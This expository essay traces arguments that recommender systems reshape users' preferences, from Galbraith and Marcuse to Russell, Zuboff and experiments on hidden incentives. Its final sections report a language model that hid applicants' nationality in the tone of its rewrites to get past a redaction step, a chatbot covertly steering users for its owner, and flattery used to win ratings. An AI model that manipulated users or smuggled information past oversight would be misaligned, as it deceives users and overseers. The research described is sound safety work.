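John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion. Economists defended the pursuit of ever greater output by arguing that it satisfies people's wants, and they declined to say that wants become less urgent as people grow richer. Galbraith found this contrary to common sense. But he conceded that it is hard to refute directly, since nobody can prove that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car, so he asked where the wants come from.

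In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argues that as a society grows richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them too. This can happen without any plan, when people want what they see their neighbours have, or deliberately, when firms advertise. He called this the "dependence effect", because wants come to depend on production. Ordinary businesses shape these wants, helped by their own customers, and gain sales as a result.

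To show why this undermines the case for more output, Galbraith imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, it would be reasonable to applaud the search for goods that quieted them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every effort to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether the solution was "more goods or fewer demons".

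A small calculation gives the same result. A household has ten wants and can afford to satisfy eight. A firm advertises a new product, and the household comes to want it and, after a pay rise, buys it. The household now satisfies nine wants out of eleven. Satisfied wants and the firm's sales have each gone up by one, but two wants are still unsatisfied, as before. The household may be better off than it would have been without the advertisement, if the product gives real pleasure, but showing that takes evidence other than the sale.

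The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* that Galbraith's conclusion did not follow. He argued that very few wants are innate, perhaps only those for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want nearly everything else by seeing others enjoy it. His best example is literature, since nobody would want to read novels if nobody wrote them. Production therefore creates this want as surely as it creates the want for a new car. If wants that arise in this way had little value, literature would have little value too.

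This is a good answer to the claim that a want must originate with a person in order to matter, and Galbraith did write as though it must. Someone who came to love Schubert because her friends took her to concerts got the taste from others, but it is still hers. Likewise, a person's interest in football is no less genuine just because a recommender introduced them to it.

But Hayek's reply doesn't answer Galbraith's other point, that sales are poor evidence of benefit when the seller helped to create the want. This remains true even if many such wants are valuable. In the example, the count is the same whether the household learned to love novels or was talked into buying a useless gadget. Hayek shows that a learned want can be worth having, but this doesn't establish that any particular one is.

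Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what people want, because its competitors, and people's family and friends, influence them too. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusion would have some force if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, and the answer may differ from one market to another. A soap manufacturer in 1961 advertised alongside its rivals and could tell only roughly, from total sales some weeks later, whether its advertising had worked. A company that chooses most of what a person watches, and records each response, has fewer competitors for that person's attention and much better information. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is enough to determine anyone's wants.

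Competition also cancels out less of these influences than Hayek supposed. Soap manufacturers' advertising may leave each brand's market share unchanged and still lead people to buy more soap. Galbraith was particularly concerned that firms advertise private goods far more than anyone advertises schools or parks, so people's wants are pushed mostly towards private goods.

### Marcuse's false needs

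Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Marxist Frankfurt School, argues in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that industrial society sustains itself by implanting false needs in its members. He defines these as needs that "particular social interests" impose on individuals in order to repress them, and that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He includes most people's needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. In his view, only the vital needs, for food, clothing and housing at the standard a society can provide, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

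Marcuse took from Heidegger the idea that technology brings with it a way of seeing the world and so is not neutral equipment. In a later chapter he quotes Heidegger as saying that modern man treats everything that exists as raw material for production. His own additions came mainly from Marx. Heidegger had denied that the ordering of nature is at bottom a human scheme for profit, whereas Marcuse attributes the manipulation of needs to "vested interests". He also says that the power of the machine is only the stored-up power of human beings, which they could redirect.

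Marcuse holds that products themselves, and not just advertising, indoctrinate people. Cars, houses and entertainment bring habits and attitudes that tie consumers to the producers and, through them, to the whole social order. If a worker and his boss watch the same television programme and visit the same resorts, he argues, the worker now shares the needs that help to preserve the existing order, but classes have not disappeared. Sales matter less here than in Galbraith, because the dominant interests gain mainly from the absence of opposition, since comfortable people see little reason to change anything.

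Marcuse and Galbraith describe opposite changes. Galbraith's firms multiply wants, and each new want is an opportunity to sell something. Marcuse's society also creates wants, but he considers it distinctive in that it suffocates wants it could not satisfy without changing itself, above all the want for liberation. People then want less of what they lack, which closes the gap between what they want and what they get. This is closer than Galbraith's account to the idea of making preferences easier to satisfy. It would look like a success in an opinion poll about contentment, because Marcuse expects people to be content, a condition he calls "euphoria in unhappiness".

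Hayek's point about learned wants applies to only one part of Marcuse's argument. Like Galbraith, Marcuse judges needs by their origin when he writes that false needs remain products of a repressive society no matter how far a person identifies with them and finds satisfaction in them. But he also judges needs by their effects, which Hayek's example of literature does not address. He would object to a taste for overtime that keeps people in unnecessary work because of what it does to them, wherever the taste came from.

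Marcuse considers the objection that critics like him exaggerate the power of the media. He replies that it misses the point, because people come to radio and television as "preconditioned receptacles of long standing". This concedes more than he seems to notice, because if people were already conditioned before they bought a television, it may have changed them very little. A critic would need some way to separate television's effect from everything that came before, and Marcuse, like Anders, gives up the baseline that would make this possible.

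Marcuse is more careful about who may decide which needs are false. "What tribunal can possibly claim the authority of decision?" he asks, and answers that none can. Individuals have to answer for themselves, but only once they are free to do so, because their answer is not their own as long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them. If someone says they like an evening of television, that doesn't settle whether the need is false, and nobody else has the right to settle it for them. Marcuse offers no test for when a person is free enough to be believed.

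## Russell's argument about click-through algorithms

Wiener wrote separately about machines that learn and a machine that governs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, combined the two ideas in *Human Compatible* (2019) and argued that such machines already choose what people see on social media. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell writes that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like to click on. The algorithm can then show a predictable user items that they will probably click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to raise its reward. The consequences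 he lists include a resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

In April 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff, quoted Russell's passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* and called its claim "pretty bold and surprising". The answer depends on which part of the passage is in question, because Russell makes a theoretical claim about optimisers, a psychological claim about people and a historical claim about the last decade or so.

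In theory, if a recommender's choices affect what people will click on later, the choices that earn the most clicks may include some that change people. The word "may" makes this hard to dispute, but Russell writes as though changing people were always the best policy. He defines click-through only in terms of the items on the screen, and an algorithm that maximised only that would show people what they already like. His argument needs an algorithm that also counts later clicks.

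Russell's psychological claim is that recommendations can move people's views, and that people with extreme views are easier to serve. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) offers some support from a simulation of a user with an initial prejudice and an opinion that ranges from −1 to +1. The recommender collected a larger share of clicks when the user's opinion was more extreme, and under most settings the opinion became more extreme than the initial prejudice. This shows that Russell's story is coherent, although the researchers chose the rule for how the user responds.

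Even if real people respond in the same way, Russell's argument doesn't single out politics. Someone who clicks on nine out of ten knitting videos produces as many clicks as someone who clicks on nine out of ten videos about a stolen election, so an algorithm can increase clicks by creating enthusiasts of any kind. A 2020 profile of Russell in Quanta Magazine includes a researcher's report that YouTube led viewers from videos about jogging to ones about ultramarathons, and from vegetarianism to veganism. To explain a turn to fascism in particular, Russell's argument must also assume that political extremism is easier to induce than other enthusiasms, or that it produces more clicks once induced.

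The historical claim is that deployed algorithms found this strategy and that the political damage followed. It is the least certain of the three claims, because extremist movements have many possible causes and people can find extreme material without a recommender's help. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* reports that nearly 55% of referrals to far-right videos came from outside links, searches or the YouTube homepage, although the homepage is also full of recommendations.

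### When changing a user pays

Suppose a user clicks on half of whatever a feed shows. The feed could instead spend five rounds showing partisan videos, which this user clicks on only 30% of the time. After the fifth round the user has become a partisan and clicks on 90% of partisan videos. Over n rounds, where n is at least 5, the expected number of clicks is

serving present tastes: 0.5n

pushing first: 5 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (n − 5)

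For the first five rounds, pushing the user gets 0.2 fewer clicks a round than serving present tastes, a total loss of one click. After that it gets 0.4 more a round, so it takes another two and a half rounds to make up the loss. Over seven rounds, pushing gets 3.3 clicks and serving present tastes gets 3.5, while over eight rounds the totals are 4.2 and 4.0. An ideal optimiser will therefore leave the user alone if it maximises clicks over seven rounds, but will make the user a partisan if it maximises them over eight.

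The result is similar for a system that discounts later clicks instead of stopping at a fixed round. If the user stays indefinitely, the push increases the discounted total of clicks when the discount factor γ is above about 0.80 (γ⁵ > 1/3).

The feed can get more clicks even if the user has not become keener on videos in general. Suppose the new partisan clicks on 90% of partisan videos but only 10% of everything else. A feed that mixed the two kinds equally would still get 0.5 clicks a round, as before. The algorithm gets more clicks only because it can now leave out the kind the user rarely clicks on. In Russell's argument, this is why a click-maximiser benefits when users are predictable.

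How long a round lasts matters as much as how many rounds the system counts. If a round is one five-minute video, eight rounds fit into 40 minutes, and a system that optimises only for the current session could gain from the push. If a round instead takes a week of viewing, the push produces a net gain only in the eighth week, and a system that learns from a few days of data would register only the initial loss.

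### Freitas-Groff's challenge

Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but doubts that current ones do. Freitas-Groff argues that making people more predictable is probably hard, so any gain from it would be small compared with noise and with the gains from showing people what they already want.

The point about present tastes is strong, because the better a recommender is at finding out what people want, the less it gains by changing what they want. In the example, the feed gets 0.5 clicks a round if it leaves the user alone. If it could raise this to 0.7 by learning the user's existing tastes better, it would lose 0.4 clicks a round during the push and gain only 0.2 a round afterwards, so it would break even at 15 rounds instead of seven and a half.

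Noise seems less of an obstacle for a very large platform. If the push works on only one user in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged, the average gain is 0.004 clicks a round, and the push yields a net increase in clicks after 255 rounds. To distinguish so small a gain from chance, the platform would need about 125,000 independent observations of users who had been pushed and as many of users who had not. A platform with a billion users could collect that many, though it could not get them from a single user.

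Getting those observations may be the harder problem. A feed that shows a partisan video at random one time in ten will show five in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. The algorithm also has to attribute the later clicks to those five videos rather than to everything else the person saw. A gradual change would be easier to discover, since one or two videos would already have some effect.

Freitas-Groff also objects that some apparent changes in preferences are only changes in information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos without wanting anything new. In a reply to the post, Ozzie Gooen doubted that the distinction is so clear, and asked whether a political division over abortion would count as a difference in preferences or in information. Gooen is right that the two often change together, but an experiment could partly separate them by telling both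 groups about the channel and then comparing what they choose.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation than Russell's: people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximiser shows it to them. This may make them more extreme and lead them to click on more of it, but the algorithm would have shown them the same content even if they had not changed. Freitas-Groff preferred this explanation too. It also fits later findings. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile political posts that users did not prefer, and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

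The two explanations make different predictions about content that people don't yet like. In the worked example, the feed shows partisan videos while they get 0.3 clicks a round, although it could get 0.5 by showing something else. If partisan videos got 0.6 from the start, even a myopic feed would show them, so nobody could tell from its choices whether it was exploiting the change in the user. Reallyeli proposed a similar test, in which an algorithm would choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do. If it chose the second because of the later clicks, that would support Russell.

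Freitas-Groff had a different experiment in mind. One group uses a recommender and another does not, then researchers put both in the same environment to see whether the first group has become more predictable. This would test whether people change, but not why the algorithm showed them what it did. Another commenter, SamClarke, pointed out that Russell's claim doesn't require an algorithm to intend anything. Training selects whichever model scores best, so the claim is only that changing users is part of what made the selected model score well.

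### Which deployed recommenders look ahead

The most useful lead in the replies came from a commenter, Flodorner, who pointed to Facebook's notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that Facebook built to run reinforcement learning on its products. Facebook had used supervised models that predicted clicks and other interactions to decide which push notifications to send. These models missed effects that appeared long after a notification or that nobody could trace back to it. For certain types of notification, Facebook replaced them with a model that estimates the total later reward with and without the notification, and sends it when the difference is large enough. The reward counts activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

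This rewards the system for causing activity, not just for predicting it. A notification to someone who was about to open the app anyway earns little reward, because the person's expected activity is almost the same with or without it. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity, which grew as the model retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. A second model, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly use.

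Horizon also includes a tool for checking whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the user's situation that the system's actions change and that predicts reward. If it finds none, the engineers can use a simpler method that estimates the return from each action separately. This is close to a check for the incentive that Russell describes, but the feature could be something other than a preference, such as the number of notifications the user has received this week. Flodorner noted that the incentive to change preferences depends on which features Facebook used, and Gauci and colleagues describe these only in general terms. The system also has little opportunity to persuade users, because it chooses only whether to send a notification.

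YouTube's recommender has more influence, since it chooses the videos. Google's *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) presents a long-horizon method tested in live experiments on YouTube. In February 2019 Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, told a conference about another YouTube algorithm, called Reinforce. The New Statesman quoted Chen as saying "We can really lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending what is familiar.

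This was meant to broaden people's tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. It resembles what Russell alleged, but people with broader tastes may well be harder to predict. The effects were also small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the live tests of reinforcement learning at YouTube changed watch time by less than one percent, and that each test measured one component of the system rather than a replacement of the whole. A fraction of a percent is a lot of viewing on YouTube, but a change that small makes it unlikely that these components greatly altered the average user's preferences during the tests.

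*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about a later system, which YouTube launched first on its watch page and then on its home page and in Shorts. For each candidate video, the model estimates how much more reward will follow if the user clicks on it than if the user abandons the page. The main reward measures satisfaction with what people watch, and the total includes discounted later rewards from anywhere on YouTube. When the researchers set the value of abandoning the page to zero, the watch page's own contribution rose by 0.2%, but YouTube as a whole did 0.46% worse. The deployed model was therefore giving up some reward on the watch page for more elsewhere.

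YouTube's ranking has taken later rewards into account since at least 2024, but perhaps not much later ones. Wu and colleagues train the model on users' histories from the past few days and the rewards recorded in them. If a change in someone's tastes took a month to increase rewards, the increase would fall outside the history that contained the videos responsible. The first version improved YouTube's main measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a better model of how people scan a page added 0.66%. The researchers did not report measuring what people wanted before and after, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the model served existing tastes better or changed them.

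Companies can also make a system optimise for later outcomes through their choice of reward. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video platform that rewards its recommender for likes, shares, comments and viewing time. Its engineers set the weight of each by studying how it relates to the time people later spend in the app.

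Wang and colleagues at Pinterest chose their recommender's rewards by studying what occasional users do before they become regular ones. They took users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and tried to predict which of them would be active on at least three days a week for the next two. About 4% were. Saving images and following one image to another in depth were among the best predictors, so the recommender now earns reward for producing that behaviour. Pinterest's engineers had therefore done the long-range prediction themselves.

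This isn't evidence that Pinterest changes preferences. Wang and colleagues describe part of their evidence as observational, and someone planning a wedding might save more images and come back more often whatever Pinterest shows them. Their results also don't show an advantage for narrow tastes, because exploring several subjects in depth also predicted a lasting increase in use. They cite earlier work suggesting that feedback loops built on short-term signals can make content more uniform and drive people away. If that is right, optimising over a longer horizon gives a recommender some incentive not to narrow people's interests.

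*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes another Pinterest method tested on 24 million users, notes that typical recommenders still mainly optimised for immediate measures such as click-through rate. Research on longer-term objectives continues. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a recommender trained on the discounted reward of a whole session did better than supervised ones on every estimate of long-term value, although these estimates came from past data rather than a live test.

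X published code for its feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. The published scoring formula has no term for what the user will do next week, but one of the reactions it counts is following the post's author, which affects what the user sees for a long time afterwards. The ranker bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today, so if someone's interests change, for whatever reason, the feed will soon change too.

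### Zuboff's version of the argument

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School made a similar claim in the same year, but based it on business motives. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* traces the business model to Google in 2001, when investors were pressing the company for revenue. Google already kept records of people's searches, and began using them to predict which advertisements users would click on. Advertisers became its customers, paying for predictions about users.

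Companies that sell predictions compete to make them accurate. Zuboff argues that they first gathered more data, then more varied data from people's homes, cars and bodies. Eventually they realised that the surest way to predict behaviour is "to intervene at its source and shape it". Her examples include an app that times a "buy" button for the end of a run, when the runner's endorphins are rising, and the game *Pokémon Go*, which led players to shops and restaurants that had paid for the visits.

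Dubarle saw in 1948 that rulers could get more stable forecasts by changing the people they forecast. Zuboff argues that companies have the same motive and can also profit from acting on it. She calls economics the puppet master and technology the puppet, so in her account it doesn't matter whether an algorithm discovers this strategy, because managers can discover it and hire engineers to carry it out. Making a recommender myopic therefore doesn't protect people from a company that has already decided what it wants them to do.

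Like Russell, Zuboff conflates prediction with profit. A restaurant wants customers and will not pay much for an accurate forecast that it will have none. Zuboff partly recognises this when she writes that businesses now compete to offer guaranteed outcomes.

Zuboff also claims less than Russell about how people change. In one of her examples, a system shuts off a car's engine when the driver is late with an insurance payment. This makes drivers' behaviour more predictable, but it doesn't give them a new desire to pay for insurance. She writes that the companies have no interest in reforming souls and don't care about people's motives as long as people act as required. Most of her examples therefore show companies steering behaviour without clearly changing preferences.

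That makes her claim easier to support, since it requires only evidence that companies try to shape behaviour and sometimes succeed, and advertising alone provides plenty. Zuboff also claims "unprecedented accuracy, intimacy, and effectiveness", based partly on interviews with people who build these systems. A data scientist at a drugstore chain told her that even if the technology works on just 5% of people, it has made them do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. Someone in that job has an incentive to believe the technology works, and only a comparison with similar customers who weren't targeted would show whether it does.

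## The 2020 experiments on auto-induced distributional shift

Russell's argument applies only to an algorithm that benefits from the clicks its users will make later, so a natural precaution is to train the algorithm on present reward only. Krueger and colleagues tested this precaution in small simulations and found that engineers could undo it by adding a standard tuning procedure on top of the training, even if they left the reward unchanged.

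Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented an earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019. In an announcement for a Cambridge seminar on it, Bova (2019) gave the example of a program that predicts when someone wants coffee. The program learns that the person has coffee in the morning, so when they try to sleep in, it wakes them up. This looks like a mistake at the time, but it makes the prediction come true.

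### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A recommender causes auto-induced distributional shift, a change in its own input data, when its recommendations bring in different users or change its existing ones. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. For example, if a crash-prediction system's warnings get drivers to brake in time, the system causes a welcome shift by reducing the number of crashes.

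Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, so the incentive to memorise them is present. Engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test questions out of the training data.

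Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain that designers can remove an incentive to influence people by limiting what the system can do to them, or perhaps by penalising influence heavily. If designers hide the incentive instead, influencing people would still improve the system's results, but its training would ignore that gain. Krueger and colleagues worry that hiding the incentive is fragile, since engineers who don't know they are relying on it may change the training procedure and accidentally expose the incentive.

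A recommender that doesn't change its users' tastes may have failed to learn how, so its behaviour doesn't show whether the incentive to change them is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", a programming term for small checks of a single property. Their tests are tasks so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

### The cooperation test

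In the main unit test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both this choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more in the current round than cooperating, whatever the learner did in the previous round. But cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor γ, the extra 1 in the next round is worth γ now, so cooperating gives a higher total discounted reward whenever γ is above 1/2.

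A myopic learner has γ = 0 and should always defect. The test is meant to detect cooperation, which, like showing football to a gardener, gives up reward now for an easier situation later. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

The basic learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed. With γ at 0, only the current round's reward counts, and the learner can no longer change its previous choice, so training pushes it towards defecting. These learners almost always passed the test.

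Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a procedure that engineers use to tune a model's settings while it learns. It works as follows:

1. Train many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, for an interval of T rounds.
2. Rank them by their reward in the last of those rounds.
3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. Slightly alter every learner's learning rate, which controls how fast it changes, and start again.

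The ranking and copying form an outer loop around the ordinary training, which is the inner loop. Each copy includes everything the learner has learned, so copying a learner also spreads any tendency it has to cooperate.

With this outer loop and a large population, learners often cooperated, even though their reward was unchanged and the inner loop was still fully myopic. The outer loop caused this by comparing learners whose past actions differed. A learner that cooperates with probability p earns p/2 − 1/2 in an average round, which is −0.05 at p = 0.9 and −0.45 at p = 0.1. The more cooperative learner therefore usually ranks higher and gets copied, even though either learner would have earned more in that round by defecting.

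Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. It was also more common when the interval T was short, because the outer loop then ran more often. Learners cooperated even when T was 1 and the outer loop used only a single round's reward. These results for short intervals are surprising if one thinks of the outer loop as simply lengthening the horizon.

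A case with five learners, no inner loop and T = 1 shows how this can happen. At first, all five cooperate and earn 0. Then learner A switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over learner B. In the next round, B defects after a cooperative round and earns 1/2, but A has now defected twice and earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues end the example there, saying that the outer loop copies B over A and the cycle repeats. Continuing with the payoff table gives a different ending. Copying B over A changes nothing because both already defect, so in the next round both earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0. The outer loop then copies cooperators over the defectors, and within a few rounds all five cooperate again.

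Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations for the failures and tested each separately. The first was that the outer loop optimises over a longer period, and the second was that it responds to the correlation between what a learner does now and what it did before. To isolate the longer period, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that ran REINFORCE on the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. A longer period is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, and the effect isn't limited to outer loops that copy the best-performing learners.

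To isolate the correlation, they dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning, another common algorithm. Their version kept an average of the reward that had followed each action and usually took the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picked at random. Its discount factor was 0, so it should have defected, but in 3 of 5 runs it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

The averages mislead the learner because they ignore its previous move. In a long stretch of cooperation, most cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. An occasional random defection earns 1/2, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the learner starts to defect regularly. Each defection after the first earns −1/2, so the average for defecting falls and the learner goes back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both averages hovered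 around −0.07.

The Q-learning result is weaker than 3 failures in 5 runs would suggest. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one invented memory, of a defection that earned −1/2, and set up the first round as though the learner had just cooperated. With this setup, 10 of 30 runs failed, including the original three, but without it every learner settled on defecting. The failures did persist when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves a related result for a Q-learner that plays against a copy of itself, although that learner can respond to both players' previous moves.

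The other unit test uses supervised learning. A model predicts two numbers that are each zero on average, so its best current prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses its random variation in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. The false prediction raises the current expected squared error by at least 0.25, but lowers the next round's by the variance it removes. Ordinary training passed this test too, while population-based training with large populations often failed it.

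A long A/B test can act as a similar outer loop. A version of a recommender that has made its users easier to serve is more likely to win, even if its training rewarded only immediate clicks.

### The news simulation

The unit tests contain nothing like a user, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

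Two rules then change the users. The first makes the user's type more or less common on the site, depending on how much that type likes the top article. The second always raises the type's interest in that article's topic, and rescaling slightly reduces its other interests. The second rule rests on the finding that repeated exposure makes a false story seem more accurate. Krueger and colleagues presume that people who believe a story more will also want more like it, which is plausible but goes beyond the finding. They call the whole environment "an extremely crude representation of reality".

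The experiment had 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. Every trial was run with and without population-based training, from the same random starting conditions. Every ten steps, this training selected recommenders for accuracy. With it, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and the interests also changed more overall. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

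The researchers wrote the drift into the simulation's rules, and it also happened without the outer loop. The finding is that the outer loop increased it. Even this increase could be a side effect of better prediction. A recommender that accurately predicts what a user likes will repeatedly show the same topic, and under those rules, this strengthens the user's interest in it.

Krueger and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, and with more drift above that. They concluded that only fairly strong recommenders can respond to the incentive. The comparison is inconclusive, because drift also raises accuracy. A recommender may reach 70% because it predicts well or because its users have become uniform, and the proportions of these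 cases may differ between the two training methods.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran a version of the simulation 100 times, keeping the outer loop and changing only the score it used. In one variant, the outer loop scored each recommender as if users' interests had not changed since the start, so a recommender got no credit for changing them. Interests then drifted less than under the usual score, with little loss of accuracy. Because both groups had an outer loop, this comparison is stronger evidence that the incentive itself caused some of the drift.

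The incentive did not cause all of the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because simulated users always grow fonder of whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues call such an environment unstable, meaning that a system can do harm in it without any incentive to do so. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be more stable, since most people encounter many different influences and can think critically about them. If so, removing the incentive would protect real users better than it protected the simulated ones, but rerunning the simulation cannot establish that.

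The increase also depended on the settings. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than the users' interests. They conjecture that if interests change too abruptly, recommenders have to relearn their predictions, and the outer loop has less opportunity to exploit the change.

### Context swapping

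Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next ranks the learners.

In the cooperation test, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the learner that takes its place gains the 1. Because population-based training ranks learners against each other, cooperating helps a rival get copied. A learner's reward also no longer depends on its own previous move, so the correlation that misled Q-learning disappears. Swapping learners brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

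Context swapping failed in the news simulation. Combined with population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users drifted, and without population-based training it mostly hindered learning. All 20 copies of the site began with the same users, but the groups soon diverged, so each swap moved a recommender to users who needed different recommendations from the previous group. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the technique doesn't suit this kind of environment.

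With more runs, Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping reduced drift at first, because constant moves slowed the recommenders' learning. Later it increased drift, because practice on varied users made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often. The researchers also point out that learners eventually return to copies they have already visited, so swapping weakens the incentive to invest in a group of users but does not remove it.

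The method would also be hard to apply on a real platform because it assumes that the copies do not influence each other. A company would have to divide its users into separate groups and rotate its recommenders among them, but on a social network, people in one group would still read and share posts from the others.

### Later work on hidden incentives

Research on performative prediction, which also took off in 2020, studies the same loop with a different aim. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe that aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models produce. They distinguish two targets. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data the first has produced. It is performatively optimal if it does better on the data it produces than any other model does on the data that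 model produces.

In the cooperation test, always defecting is stable, because after a defection the best immediate response is to defect again. Always cooperating is optimal but not stable, because a learner that has just cooperated could earn 1/2 by defecting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond only mildly to changes in the model, so ordinary retraining resembles the myopic learner. A navigation company has good reason to look for the optimal model instead, so that it doesn't send every driver down the same empty road. In a recommender, the optimal model may be one that has changed its users, which Krueger and colleagues wanted to prevent.

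Some of this work treats changes in who the users are as a problem in its own right. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models groups of users as competing species. A group's fitness is how accurately the system predicts it, so each retraining helps determine which groups grow. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask what a company can infer about potential users from existing ones when its predictions affect both. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

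The phrase "hidden incentive" has since acquired a second meaning. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conversations the chatbot subtly steered them towards an aim that benefited its owner. That incentive was hidden from the user, whereas the incentive in the 2020 experiments was supposed to be hidden from the learner, and the danger was that it might not stay hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses the newer sense when it cites evidence that agents with hidden incentives can change people's beliefs in the short term.

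Outer loops are now also used to train language models, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). Such a loop might reveal an incentive to change people if it ranks models by ratings from users who have been talking to them for weeks, but not if it ranks them by their scores on puzzles with fixed answers, which involve no users.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the most direct successor to the cooperation test, deliberately uses myopia as a safety measure. It trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds sensible. The agent gains nothing by setting up a chance to collect reward later through some trick.

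One of their experiments gave a language model loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that difference to decide. The model did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

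The researchers then passed the rewritten text to a frozen copy of a model, let that model make the decision, and rewarded the first step according to the result instead of judging the text directly. The smuggling returned even though the agent was still myopic. Its immediate reward now contained information about what happened next, much as a single round's reward did in the cooperation test when T was 1.

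MONA has no effect on tricks that take only one step. An agent can still gain by making its overseer think well of an action, and a chatbot can still earn a high rating for a single reply by telling users what they want to hear.

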